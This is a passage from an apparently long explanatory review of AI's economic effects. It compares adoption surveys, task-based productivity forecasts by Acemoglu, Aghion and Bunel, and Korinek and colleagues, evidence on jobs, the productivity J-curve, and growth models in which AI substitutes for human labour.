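The lag also depends on when the count starts. Fink and colleagues updated the study with 31 technologies in 139 countries and found an average lag of 41 years. The lag was 49 years for electricity, 14 for personal computers, 6 for the internet and 2 for 4G mobile networks. Electric cars have a lag of 37 years because the count begins with a General Motors prototype from 1973. For AI, the count could begin with the research programmes of the 1950s or with ChatGPT in 2022. The figure for 4G is low partly because it includes people who live within reach of a network, whether or not they use it.

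Extending the trend towards shorter adoption lags doesn't help predict how fast AI will be adopted either. If the lag shrinks by 4.3 years per decade, starting from the personal computer, which the study dates to 1973, it reaches zero for technologies invented around 2006. Comin and Hobijn note that the trend can't continue forever.

How soon people adopt a technology is a different question from how much they end up using it. Comin and Mestieri (2013), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why has Income Diverged?*, found that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, while falling further behind in how much they eventually use them. Early adoption is therefore weak evidence of heavy use later. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, also found that technologies stop following the logistic curve,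 or S-curve, once the data include how intensively people use them. This matters for economic forecasts because the S-curve describes the share of firms that have a technology, and output depends on how they use it.

Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the best-known study of the step from first use to deep use, examines electricity in American factories. Edison opened a central power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5 percent of factories' mechanical power around 1900 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Steam-powered factories ran all their machines from one engine through shafts and belts. Replacing the engine with one big electric motor saved some fuel but changed little else. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor, because owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work and put up lighter,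 single-storey buildings. Few owners wanted to make these changes while their existing factories were still usable.

This history is a weak guide to AI. Samples of 15 or 31 technologies are small, and many of the entries are near-duplicates, such as cars and trucks or 3G and 4G. Fink and colleagues chose technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so their data can't be used to estimate how often promising technologies stall. Only a few were general-purpose technologies, and their adoption lags varied widely. Unlike all of them, AI may be able to do some of the work of installing itself, which would affect how fast it is adopted.

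### How many firms and people use AI now

Estimates of how much Americans use AI range from a few percent to nearly 90 percent because they count different things. The Census Bureau surveys firms, and a separate quarterly survey, summarised in FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, covers workers. Ramp, which sells corporate cards and spending software, counts how many businesses in its data pay for AI. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) presents Ramp's figure alongside one from a 97-country survey by the consultancy McKinsey.

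| What counts as use | Period | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours in which workers use generative AI | Second quarter of 2026 | 6.3% | FRED Blog |
| Firms that used AI in any business function in the past two weeks | To 1 November 2026 | 25.0% | Kent Applied |
| Workers who used generative AI for work in the past week | Second quarter of 2026 | 39.2% | FRED Blog |
| Businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI that month | September 2026 | 55.9% | Benaich |
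| Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI in at least one function | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | Benaich |

Estimates of AI adoption differ partly because of how the survey question is worded. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking firms about AI "in producing goods or services" and began asking about AI in "any of its business functions". The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) reports that the share answering yes rose from about 10 to 17 percent. The old question would have missed a bookkeeper's use of AI at a furniture company, for example, because bookkeeping doesn't produce furniture. Some early papers had taken the low figures as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among firms.

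Even the new, broader question may miss much of firms' AI use. European statisticians give firms a list of eight AI technologies and ask which they use. In Europe, five times as many firms use AI for any purpose as use it for production. Economists at the St. Louis Fed applied the European pattern to American answers from early 2025 and predicted that 34 percent of American firms would report some use, twice the share measured with the new question.

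The Bureau reworded the question again in October 2026, after an executive order had directed federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". Firms now have to say whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI. Willison wondered whether the new term would affect the answers. So far it does not seem to have. The share of firms reporting use fell from 24.6 to 24.2 percent and then rose to 25.0.

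Estimates of AI adoption depend even more on whether surveys count firms or workers. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) compared three surveys from late 2025 and found that 18 percent of firms had adopted AI, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for work, and 78 percent of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. These figures can all be right. About 57 percent of American firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9 percent with at least 250 employ more than half of all workers and are the most likely to use AI.

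Firm size explains only part of this gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weights firms by employment within a single survey, which raises the share from 18 to 32 percent. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the samples, the questions and the people answering. Allen suggests that senior executives, whose answers produced the 78 percent figure, may feel pressure to report that they use AI.

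Payment records avoid the problems of self-reporting but have others. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) points out that Ramp's payment data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. The businesses in Ramp's data also may not resemble the rest of the economy. AI companies' usage data cover every conversation on their own systems but none elsewhere, and the logs seldom show the user's job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that measures built from chat logs tend to assign conversations to generic activities that many occupations share.

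The number of people who use AI is a poor measure of how much they use it. Two in five workers use generative AI in a given week, but they use it in only 6.3 percent of all work hours. If they work as long as everyone else, that is about a sixth of their own hours. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in four countries and found that 69 percent of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 57 percent of American firms that use AI use it in three or fewer business functions. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), economists at the Federal Reserve Board, conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that adoption is growing rapidly, although most firms use AI lightly or not at all.

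Hours are the most useful of these measures for predicting output, but they are among the least certain because workers have to estimate their own use.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, as electricity did. *AI as Normal Technology* divides the process into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention produces new methods and capabilities, such as a language model, and innovation turns them into products. Diffusion begins with early adopters and continues as people and organisations adapt how they work. A review in the legal journal Jotwell gives an example from law: one company trains a better model, another builds a legal research tool on it, and someone then has to persuade law firms to use it. Most of the progress in generative AI so far has been invention.

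If each stage has its own speed limit, models could improve twice as fast without speeding up diffusion. Narayanan also stresses the gap between a model's test results and a useful product. Diffusion takes time because firms have to learn what AI is good for, redesign jobs around it and establish who is responsible for its mistakes. Regulation can slow it further where errors are dangerous. On this view, most firms have yet to reorganize their work around AI, much like the factory owners who replaced their steam engines with electric motors but kept the old belts.

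Critics reply that AI adoption doesn't have to wait for new infrastructure. Electrification needed power stations, cables and motors, and the car needed roads and petrol stations, but AI reaches people through computers, phones and networks they already have. The short lags for the internet and mobile networks support this. Still, existing networks mostly speed up first use. A law firm can open an account with an AI company in minutes, but it may take years to decide which work to use AI for.

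AI agents could shorten that second period. An agent that can operate a firm's existing software and follow its written procedures could take over work much as a new employee does, without the firm redesigning the office around it. The evidence for this is mixed. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40 percent of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the share stayed at 22 percent. Small organisations have fewer specialists to prepare for agents, so they should be catching up if agents needed little preparation.

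Chatbots have also spread unusually fast. Bengio and colleagues estimate that at least 700 million people were using leading AI systems every week by early 2026, a faster spread than the personal computer's, although they think adoption is still below 10 percent across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) compared technologies by the time since each one's first mass-market product and found that overall use of generative AI had grown faster than use of the personal computer or the internet. Use at work, where AI has to spread to change output, had grown only about as fast as use of the personal computer. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such comparisons count people who use AI only occasionally.

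The forum post *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* objects instead to the word "normal". It argues that when machines replaced muscle power, people could turn to mental work, but that they have no obvious alternative if machines replace mental work too. This argument is about how much change AI will eventually bring, and it could be right even if AI spreads as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect.

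The evidence so far supports the critics on first use and Narayanan and Kapoor on depth of use. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) finds that at least a fifth of workers use AI in their jobs in more than 80 percent of occupations, but that at least half do so in only 40 percent of occupations. Yotzov and colleagues found that AI use was higher at younger firms. That would fit with old routines holding back adoption, but younger firms may also be in different industries.

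Tracking the share of work hours in which people use generative AI over several years would give better evidence. That share rose from 4.1 percent in the third quarter of 2024 to 6.3 percent in the second quarter of 2026. If it keeps rising by the same number of percentage points each year, it will reach a quarter of all work hours in about 2041, or in about 2032 if it keeps growing by the same percentage. The two paths differ by about half a percentage point in mid-2027, 1.5 points by mid-2028 and 5.5 points by mid-2030, so a few more years of surveys should be enough to tell them apart.

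Researchers could get an answer sooner by measuring delays for particular tasks. For bookkeeping, they could record when AI first matched a competent bookkeeper at an affordable price, and when a tenth of firms had handed the work to AI. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, these delays will stay long even as models improve. If agents instead remove the need to reorganise, the delays should shrink with each generation of models, in old firms as well as new ones.

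Surveys of work hours will also become less informative if agents succeed, because the current survey records the hours in which a person works with AI. When an agent does the accounts overnight on its own, nobody has any hours with AI to report. The measured share of AI-assisted hours could therefore level off even as AI takes over more of the work.

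## Turning adoption into a productivity forecast

Most economists forecast AI's effect on productivity by dividing work into tasks, estimating how much AI saves on each and adding up the savings. They rely on a rule that Charles Hulten proved in 1978. When a task becomes slightly cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP) rises by the percentage saved, multiplied by the task's share of total output.

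Nobody can estimate the saving on every task separately, so Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, multiplies averages. Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, use the same formula with different numbers:

TFP gain = share of output from tasks exposed to AI × share of those tasks where AI is profitable × saving on labour costs × labour's share of costs

By Acemoglu's figures, exposed tasks account for $20 of every $100 of output. AI is profitable on 23 percent of those tasks, worth $4.60. Wages make up 53.5 percent of that, or $2.46, and AI saves 27 percent of the wages, or 66 cents. TFP is therefore 0.66 percent higher after ten years. By Aghion and Bunel's figures, exposed tasks account for $60, the profitable ones for $30, their wages for $17.10 and the savings for $6.84, a gain of 6.8 percent.

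### Where the inputs come from

A task is exposed if AI could significantly reduce the time it takes. Acemoglu's 20 percent comes from a 2023 study that rated individual tasks, and another study of that kind found 18.5 percent for advanced countries. Aghion and Bunel prefer 60 percent, from a study that looked at the abilities each job requires. Abilities such as reading comprehension are useful in many jobs, so this method can count work as exposed even if AI would only slightly speed it up. The study also measured a share of tasks, and Aghion and Bunel assume the share of output is similar.

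Both papers base their estimates of profitability on a study of computer vision, which found that, at current costs, AI would pay for itself on 23 percent of the relevant tasks at American firms. Aghion and Bunel object that using this figure for a ten-year forecast, as Acemoglu does, implies that AI will not get any cheaper in that time. They assume that computing costs keep falling by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent. If costs fell by 50 percent a year, the share would reach about 80 percent. All these figures come from image recognition, which may be a poor guide to chatbots, because firms often have to train a vision system on their own products, while the same chatbot can draft letters and check invoices.

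The savings estimates come from studies that compared workers with and without AI. One followed customer service staff at an American firm that gradually introduced an AI assistant. Their productivity rose by 14 percent in the first month and by about 25 percent after three. An experiment with professional writing tasks found a gain of 40 percent, and one with programmers found 56 percent. Acemoglu's 27 percent is the average of 14 and 40. According to Aghion and Bunel, he left out the programmers because that experiment tested too narrow a task. Aghion and Bunel include them and use the later customer service figure, which gives an average of 40 percent.

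Aghion and Bunel meant to keep Acemoglu's labour share, so the small difference there probably comes from a revision of his paper. The MIT Stone Center sets the inputs side by side:

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | Part of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output from exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 47% |
| Exposed tasks where AI is profitable | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 33% |
| Saving on labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 17% |
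| Labour's share of costs | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 3% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 10.3 | 100% |

The ratios multiply to 10.3, so the last column uses their logarithms to calculate each one's share of the gap. Exposure and profitability together account for 80 percent. The two papers' forecasts therefore differ much more in how much work AI will do than in how much it will help with that work.

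Aghion and Bunel have the better argument on profitability, since few people expect AI's costs to stay the same for a decade. Changing only that input raises Acemoglu's result from 0.66 to 1.4 percent. Aghion and Bunel's exposure figure is harder to defend. Their broader definition of exposure includes tasks that suit AI less well, but they apply to all of them a 40 percent saving that comes from studies of tasks that suited AI well. They acknowledge how much such choices matter, and their estimates range from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points a year, depending on which published studies supply the inputs.

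### Forecasts that let AI improve

Korinek and colleagues adapt the formula for three scenarios that run from 2024 to the start of 2030. They measure the share of labour tasks that AI affects, weighted by pay, whereas Acemoglu uses a share of output. They also replace the profitable share with the share of cases in which people use AI, so slow adoption directly lowers the result. If a law firm reviews 100 contracts and uses AI for 40 of them, that share is 40 percent.

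| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Cases in which people use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost per case (natural logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain over six years | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |

Log cost savings of 0.30, 0.45 and 0.80 mean the work becomes 26, 36 and 55 percent cheaper. Multiplying the four inputs gives productivity gains of 0.7, 3.2 and 14.4 percent. The full model's results are slightly lower in the larger scenarios because tasks take up less of total spending once AI makes them cheaper, so further savings on them matter less. The gains in GDP are larger, at 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 percent, because firms also invest in more equipment. Comparing these GDP gains with Acemoglu's 0.66 percent, which is a productivity gain, would exaggerate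 the disagreement.

All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, when AI affected 14 percent of tasks and people used it in 10 percent of cases, or 1.4 percent of all work. By 2030 that share has to grow about 3-fold in the modest scenario, 9-fold in the substantial one and 21-fold in the extreme one. Surveys suggest that, at its recent pace, the share of work hours in which Americans use generative AI would grow 2.4-fold by 2030, less than even the modest scenario requires. But those surveys miss work that AI agents do alone, which the larger scenarios depend on.

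*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* uses inputs that give a productivity gain of about 20 percent over a decade, and it also forecasts how much AI will save on each task. In its experiment, more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did professional tasks that took about 26 minutes on average. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 models. People with AI earned 81 percent more per minute, before bonuses. Each task paid a fixed amount, so this mostly measures speed. Each additional year of model progress cut the time per task by about 8 percent.

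The paper extends this trend by five years, to the middle of the decade, when people with AI would be 175 percent more productive than people without it. It assumes that AI is profitable on every exposed task and otherwise keeps Acemoglu's inputs, with a labour share of 57 percent:

0.199 × 1.751 × 0.57 = 19.9 percent

The calculation treats a productivity boost as an equal cost saving. The two are close when the boost is small, since a worker who does 14 percent more per hour needs 12 percent less time for the same work. But a worker who is 175 percent more productive needs 64 percent less time, and no saving can exceed 100 percent. With a saving of 64 percent, the formula gives a gain of 7.2 percent instead of 19.9 percent. The gain would be about 12 percent if firms kept spending the same share of their budgets on these tasks and so got much more of the work done. If AI is profitable on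 only half the exposed tasks, as Aghion and Bunel assume, the 7.2 percent gain falls to 3.6 percent.

In the experiment, the gains on tasks that required other software, such as making charts in a spreadsheet and emailing them, were too small to distinguish from zero. But participants had only a text chatbot, and current agents can operate such software themselves. On analytical tasks, expert graders gave the best models' unaided answers more than 6 points out of 7, while the work of people using AI averaged about 4.3 whichever model they had. Firms that let AI finish such work alone might gain more than the experiment suggests.

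The periods have to match before anyone can compare these forecasts:

| Forecast | Total gain | Period | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.66% | 10 years | 0.07 |
| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 0.7% | 6 years | 0.12 |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 3.1% | 6 years | 0.51 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 6.8% | 10 years | 0.68 |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | 10 years | 1.8 |
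| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 13.4% | 6 years | 2.1 |

Acemoglu's total and the modest scenario's are nearly identical, but the scenario gets there in six years instead of ten.

### What the formula leaves out

Acemoglu's version counts a single saving when AI takes over a task. Jones and Tonetti argue that most of the benefit of automation comes later. A firm switches from a person to a machine when the two cost the same, so it saves nothing at first. Its savings then grow because machines improve faster than people do. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference in their rates of improvement has been at least 3 percentage points a year across industries. At that rate, a firm that hands its bookkeeping to AI when the costs are equal would pay about a quarter less after ten years than if it had kept its bookkeeper. AI has recently improved much faster than that, so a forecast based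 on today's savings would be too low.

The formula also takes the list of tasks as given. It would have counted the fuel that factory owners saved when they replaced a steam engine with an electric motor, but not what they gained by rearranging the factory. It leaves out new products and new kinds of work that AI makes possible. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy and then excludes the most important channels.

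Aghion and Bunel also make an estimate without the formula, using growth during the spread of earlier technologies, which includes the gains from reorganisation and new products that the formula misses. Output per hour in Europe grew by 1.8 percent a year before the spread of electricity and 3.1 percent during it. In the United States, growth rose from 1.4 to 2.2 percent a year with the spread of computers and the internet. If AI has similar effects, it will add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year. But these figures also include the effects of whatever else happened in those years, and two episodes can't establish what AI will do.

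Forecasts based on time saved also omit gains in the quality of work. In the experiment behind *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, AI raised total earnings per minute by 146 percent once bonuses for good work were included, and almost half of the increase came from quality. National statistics would probably miss much of the quality gain too, because improving a report doesn't raise measured output if the report sells for the same price.

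Faster research could matter more than any of this in the long run. Aghion and Bunel leave it out, so they say their estimate may be a lower bound. Korinek and colleagues include it and find a small effect by 2030. Even in their extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger than without AI, because discoveries accumulate slowly and research still needs physical work such as laboratory experiments. They also consider this a lower bound, because their model omits feedback.

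Other omissions make the formula's results too high. Saving an hour raises output only if someone uses the hour productively, and a firm may have no use for scattered savings of ten minutes. Rinehart (2026) testified to the US Senate that gains on individual tasks do not automatically appear in firms' results. AI can also lower quality when people rely on it for tasks it does badly. Aghion and Bunel add that a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs, and could keep new competitors out.

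Firms' reports suggest that the formula may be measuring the wrong thing. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of American executives, found that AI's benefits seemed to come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. If that holds more widely, better estimates of cost savings will not make the forecasts much more accurate. The survey also found that measured gains lagged behind those the executives perceived, so the benefits may be smaller than executives think.

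### What the productivity figures show

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that US output per hour outside farming rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since 2020. It has grown by 2.3 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent a year between 2007 and 2019.

This looks less remarkable in the longer record, because productivity has grown by an average of 2.2 percent a year since 1947. Growth has returned to normal after an unusually slow period. More equipment per worker can also raise output per hour without raising TFP.

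Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board find that productivity growth picked up mostly before generative AI spread, which is too early for AI to explain most of the improvement. They also find that AI's effect on total productivity appears small so far, but they think its effects will likely be large and lasting eventually.

Çakır Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, found that a few industries account for most of the productivity gains since late 2022. Productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but differences in AI use explain little of the overall increase. The association also doesn't show that AI caused the faster growth, because industries that were already improving may have adopted it sooner.

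National productivity figures are too imprecise to reveal a small effect from AI. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gave the first estimate of that quarter's annual rate, which was revised to 4.9 percent a month later. The estimate of growth over the whole year rose from 2.1 percent, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, to 2.4 percent. That 0.3-point revision is more than four times the 0.07 points a year that Acemoglu expects from AI.

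### What has happened to jobs

The formula gives the same TFP gain whether AI replaces workers or helps them work faster. To forecast employment, Korinek and colleagues have to add assumptions about how often AI replaces people, how many new tasks appear and how quickly people who lose their jobs find new ones. With these assumptions, employment in office and professional work falls by 0.5 percent by 2030 in the modest scenario, 3.9 percent in the substantial one and 21.5 percent in the extreme one.

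Unemployment depends heavily on how quickly wages adjust, and Korinek and colleagues found no agreed estimate of that speed. With the same AI as in the extreme scenario, unemployment among these workers is 24 percent if wages adjust very slowly. If wages adjust immediately, unemployment is only 2.6 percent, but their wages end up more than 42 percent lower than without AI. A forecast of mass unemployment can therefore be badly wrong even if its author is right about the technology.

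Studies of actual employment disagree. In a 2025 paper described by Karger and colleagues, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 percent relative to other workers. Older workers and less exposed occupations were little affected. Wages in the exposed jobs rose, which would fit with firms keeping experienced employees and hiring fewer beginners.

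Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not concentrated at firms that had adopted generative AI. This is strong evidence against direct replacement, which should have reduced young workers' employment most at those firms. Something else may have reduced hiring in the same occupations, such as weaker demand for the services they provide. The result is weaker evidence against any effect at all, because AI could still be responsible indirectly. A firm that doesn't use AI may lose customers to one that does, or it may stop hiring beginners because it expects to need fewer of them.

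An October 2026 analysis by the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment across the whole workforce. The mix of occupations had not clearly changed with the arrival of AI either, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). These findings are compatible with real job losses among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations were 2 percent of the workforce, a 13 percent fall in their numbers would lower total employment by about a quarter of 1 percent, a change that ordinary hiring and firing would easily hide.

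These studies suggest that young people in some occupations are finding fewer jobs, that AI may be part of the reason, and that any effect on total employment is still small. Carollo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion.

### The productivity J-curve

AI's small measured effect may mean that it is not very useful, or that its benefits take time. Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson give a reason to expect a delay, which they call the productivity J-curve. To benefit from a new general-purpose technology, firms have to retrain staff, reorganise their records and redesign how they work. Statisticians count the hours spent on this work, but mostly do not count its results as output. Measured productivity therefore falls below true productivity at first, then rises above it when the new procedures help produce goods and services that statisticians do count.

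Suppose that a firm has 100 employees and takes four of them off their usual work for a year to prepare for AI. Output falls by 4 percent while hours stay the same, so measured productivity falls by 4 percent, even though the four are building something valuable. The next year they return to their jobs, and AI raises output to 6 percent above its original level. Measured productivity jumps by 10 percent, although the real gain is 6 percent. For the whole economy, the relation is roughly:

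measured growth = true growth − (growth of unmeasured investment × its share of output) + (growth of unmeasured capital × its share of income)

Unmeasured investment is the work of preparing for AI, and unmeasured capital is the stock of procedures, data and skills that this work builds. The subtraction is larger when preparation is growing quickly but has produced little so far. The addition is larger once the stock keeps growing without firms having to keep increasing their effort.

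The J-curve can be present even if measured productivity never falls. Productivity only has to grow more slowly than it would have otherwise, which nobody can observe. The J-curve is therefore a good reason not to treat today's small effects as proof that AI is weak, but it is not evidence that large gains are coming, since a technology that never raised productivity much would look the same in its early years. In *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, Wells (2026) contrasts Brynjolfsson, who thinks AI could bring massive productivity gains, with Acemoglu, who doubts that it will. The national figures so far are compatible with both views.

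The figures would look much the same even without a J-curve. If people used AI for 1.4 percent of all work in mid-2026, as Korinek and colleagues estimate, and it made that work about 30 percent cheaper, TFP would be only 0.3 percent higher than without AI. Their three scenarios therefore predict almost the same economy for 2026. Korinek and colleagues accept that the weak effects on jobs so far fit both the modest scenario and the start of a more extreme one.

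The scenarios soon separate, however. Their adoption curves imply that AI will add about 0.1 points to TFP in the year to mid-2027 in the modest scenario, 0.3 in the substantial one and 1.1 in the extreme one. An extra 1.1 points would probably be noticeable, though economists might argue about its cause. The difference between 0.1 and 0.3 is smaller than the latest revision to annual growth in output per hour, so it will take several years of data to tell the modest and substantial scenarios apart.

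Studies of individual firms could show sooner whether AI's benefits are delayed or small. If they are delayed, firms that reorganised around AI several years ago should now be pulling ahead of similar firms that did not, after first falling behind. If they are small, the reorganised firms should have gained little. Researchers would have to record what firms spent on retraining and reorganisation as well as whether they used AI, because data on firms that only bought subscriptions would not test the J-curve.

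## Whether growth accelerates if AI can do most work

Multiplying cost savings by the share of tasks they apply to works for small changes. It is a poor guide to an economy in which AI does most of the work, because it leaves out what people do with the extra output, which growth models include. As the Stanford economist Charles Jones notes in *AI and Our Economic Future*, American growth has stayed at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. In most growth models, scarce labour keeps growth from being faster. A firm can spend its profits on more machines, but each new machine adds less if the same number of people have to run them all, and investment can't quickly produce more people. AI that can replace workers would remove this limit.

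### AI as labour that firms can buy

Erdil and Besiroglu show the effect in a model without any new technology:

output = T × N^0.7 × K^0.3

T is the fixed level of technology, N is the number of workers, human or AI, and K is capital such as machines and buildings. If firms can buy AI workers, both N and K grow with investment. Doubling both doubles output, which pays for twice as much investment, so growth doesn't slow down. Its speed depends on what an AI worker costs and how much of its income the economy saves. Growth exceeds 30 percent a year if

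cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate the cost of an AI worker by assuming that it needs as much computing power as a human brain. Their best guess is 10¹⁵ operations a second, which cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. At that cost, a savings rate of 20 percent is enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past. But if the brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second, the cost rises to $150,000 and the economy would have to save all its income. Computing prices were halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate they would make up for a tenfold error in a little over eight years. The calculation also leaves out the cost of robots. If 30 percent of the machines and AI workers wear out each year, the required savings rate doubles from 20 to 40 percent.

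### AI that speeds up research

Faster research could also raise growth. In the standard equation, the level of technology T depends on research effort R:

growth rate of T ∝ R^λ × T^(−φ)

A higher λ means extra effort speeds up discovery more, and a higher φ means new ideas get harder to find more quickly. In the long run, productivity T rises in proportion to R^(λ/φ), where R is research effort. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate of 0.32 for λ/φ in the American economy, so doubling research effort eventually raises productivity by about 25 percent. Today the extra output does little to increase the number of researchers. If AI could do research, that output would pay for more AI researchers, whose discoveries would raise output again.

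Growth then accelerates if λ/φ + β is greater than 1, where β is the percentage by which output rises when firms have 1 percent more of everything money can buy. A second factory with the same machines and the same AI staff should produce as much as the first, which suggests β is close to 1, and anything above 0.68 would be enough. History gives the theory some support, because growth accelerated while higher output allowed populations to grow, and stopped accelerating in the twentieth century as population growth slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that changes in political and economic institutions could also explain that history.

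In 2018, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that automating research with AI could raise growth rates, or even make output infinite in finite time. They also found that growth could stay modest with nearly everything automated, because spending shifts towards the essential work that is hardest to improve, which is known as the Baumol effect. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek's 2020 review of growth models, which Erdil and Besiroglu summarise, covers a similarly wide range of outcomes. Whether a forecast shows explosive or modest growth therefore depends on how much the modeller expects hard-to-improve work to limit it.

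Erdil and Besiroglu give roughly even odds that widespread automation and explosive growth will both happen this century. Anyone who accepts that estimate and gives widespread automation a 75 percent chance must therefore give explosive growth about a two-in-three chance if the automation happens.

### How much the remaining human work holds back output

Economists usually represent bottlenecks with this formula:

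Y = [aAʳ + (1 − a)Lʳ]^(1/r), where r = 1 − 1/s

Y is output, A is the work AI does, L is human work, and a is the weight of AI's work in production. The elasticity of substitution, s, measures how easily one kind of work can replace the other. If AI's work becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to human work, firms increase the ratio of AI work to human work by about s percent.

Suppose a is 0.5, A, L and Y all start at 1, and AI's work then increases while human work stays the same. If s is below 1, r is negative, so Aʳ shrinks towards zero and output approaches a cap of 0.5^(1/r). With s = 0.5, r is −1 and the cap is 2. With s = 0.9, r is −1/9 and the cap is 512. If s is 1 or more, there is no cap.

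| Elasticity (s) | Output if AI's work grows 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000,000-fold | Without limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 7.5 | 88 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 1,000 | No cap |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 250,500 | No cap |

An elasticity of substitution of 0.9 caps output, unlike an elasticity of 1, but the two still give similar output after AI's work has grown a hundredfold. The difference between 0.5 and 0.9 matters much more for forecasts of the next few decades.

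The cap also depends on how much of the work AI can do. With s = 0.5, the cap is 2 when AI's work has a weight of 50 percent, 10 at 90 percent and 100 at 99 percent. Output moves closer to the cap as AI gets better at the tasks it already does, and the cap itself rises when AI learns new tasks. Jones gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. He calls the tasks left to people "weak links" and argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of them.

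Holding human work constant leaves out what people do after AI takes over their tasks. In one of Erdil and Besiroglu's examples, AI does 90 percent of tasks with practically unlimited capacity, s is 0.5, and output rises 100-fold. The unlimited AI work raises output by a factor of 10, and people raise it by another factor of 10 by moving from all the tasks to the remaining tenth.

This partly explains why economists using similar formulas reach such different results. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that unlimited automation of all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 18 percent if s is 0.3. They hold the amount of other work fixed. If displaced workers moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already there, the same formula would give a gain of about 48 percent. The gain would probably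 be smaller, because few accountants could become electricians that easily.

### Why past data don't settle the elasticity

Nobody has measured the elasticity of substitution between general AI and people, so modellers borrow estimates for capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis with a mean of 0.3 and two other studies with estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. Erdil and Besiroglu cite a plausible range of 0.45 to 0.87. In the example above, varying only the elasticity across that range gives caps from 1.8 to about 100.

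Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. They argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labour, because firms can also respond to cheaper machines by giving them new tasks. They also cite the share of American business income that goes to computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent although computing power grew enormously. If computers could easily replace other inputs, that share would have risen as computers became cheaper.

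These estimates are based on data about machines that needed people to direct them. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) puts the elasticity of substitution between AI and human cognitive work below 1 while AI is a tool, and above 1 once AI can do every essential task alone. Data from the first period can't establish whether or when the second will begin. The estimates also describe moderate changes in the ratio of machines to workers, while growth forecasts apply them to increases of a thousandfold or more.

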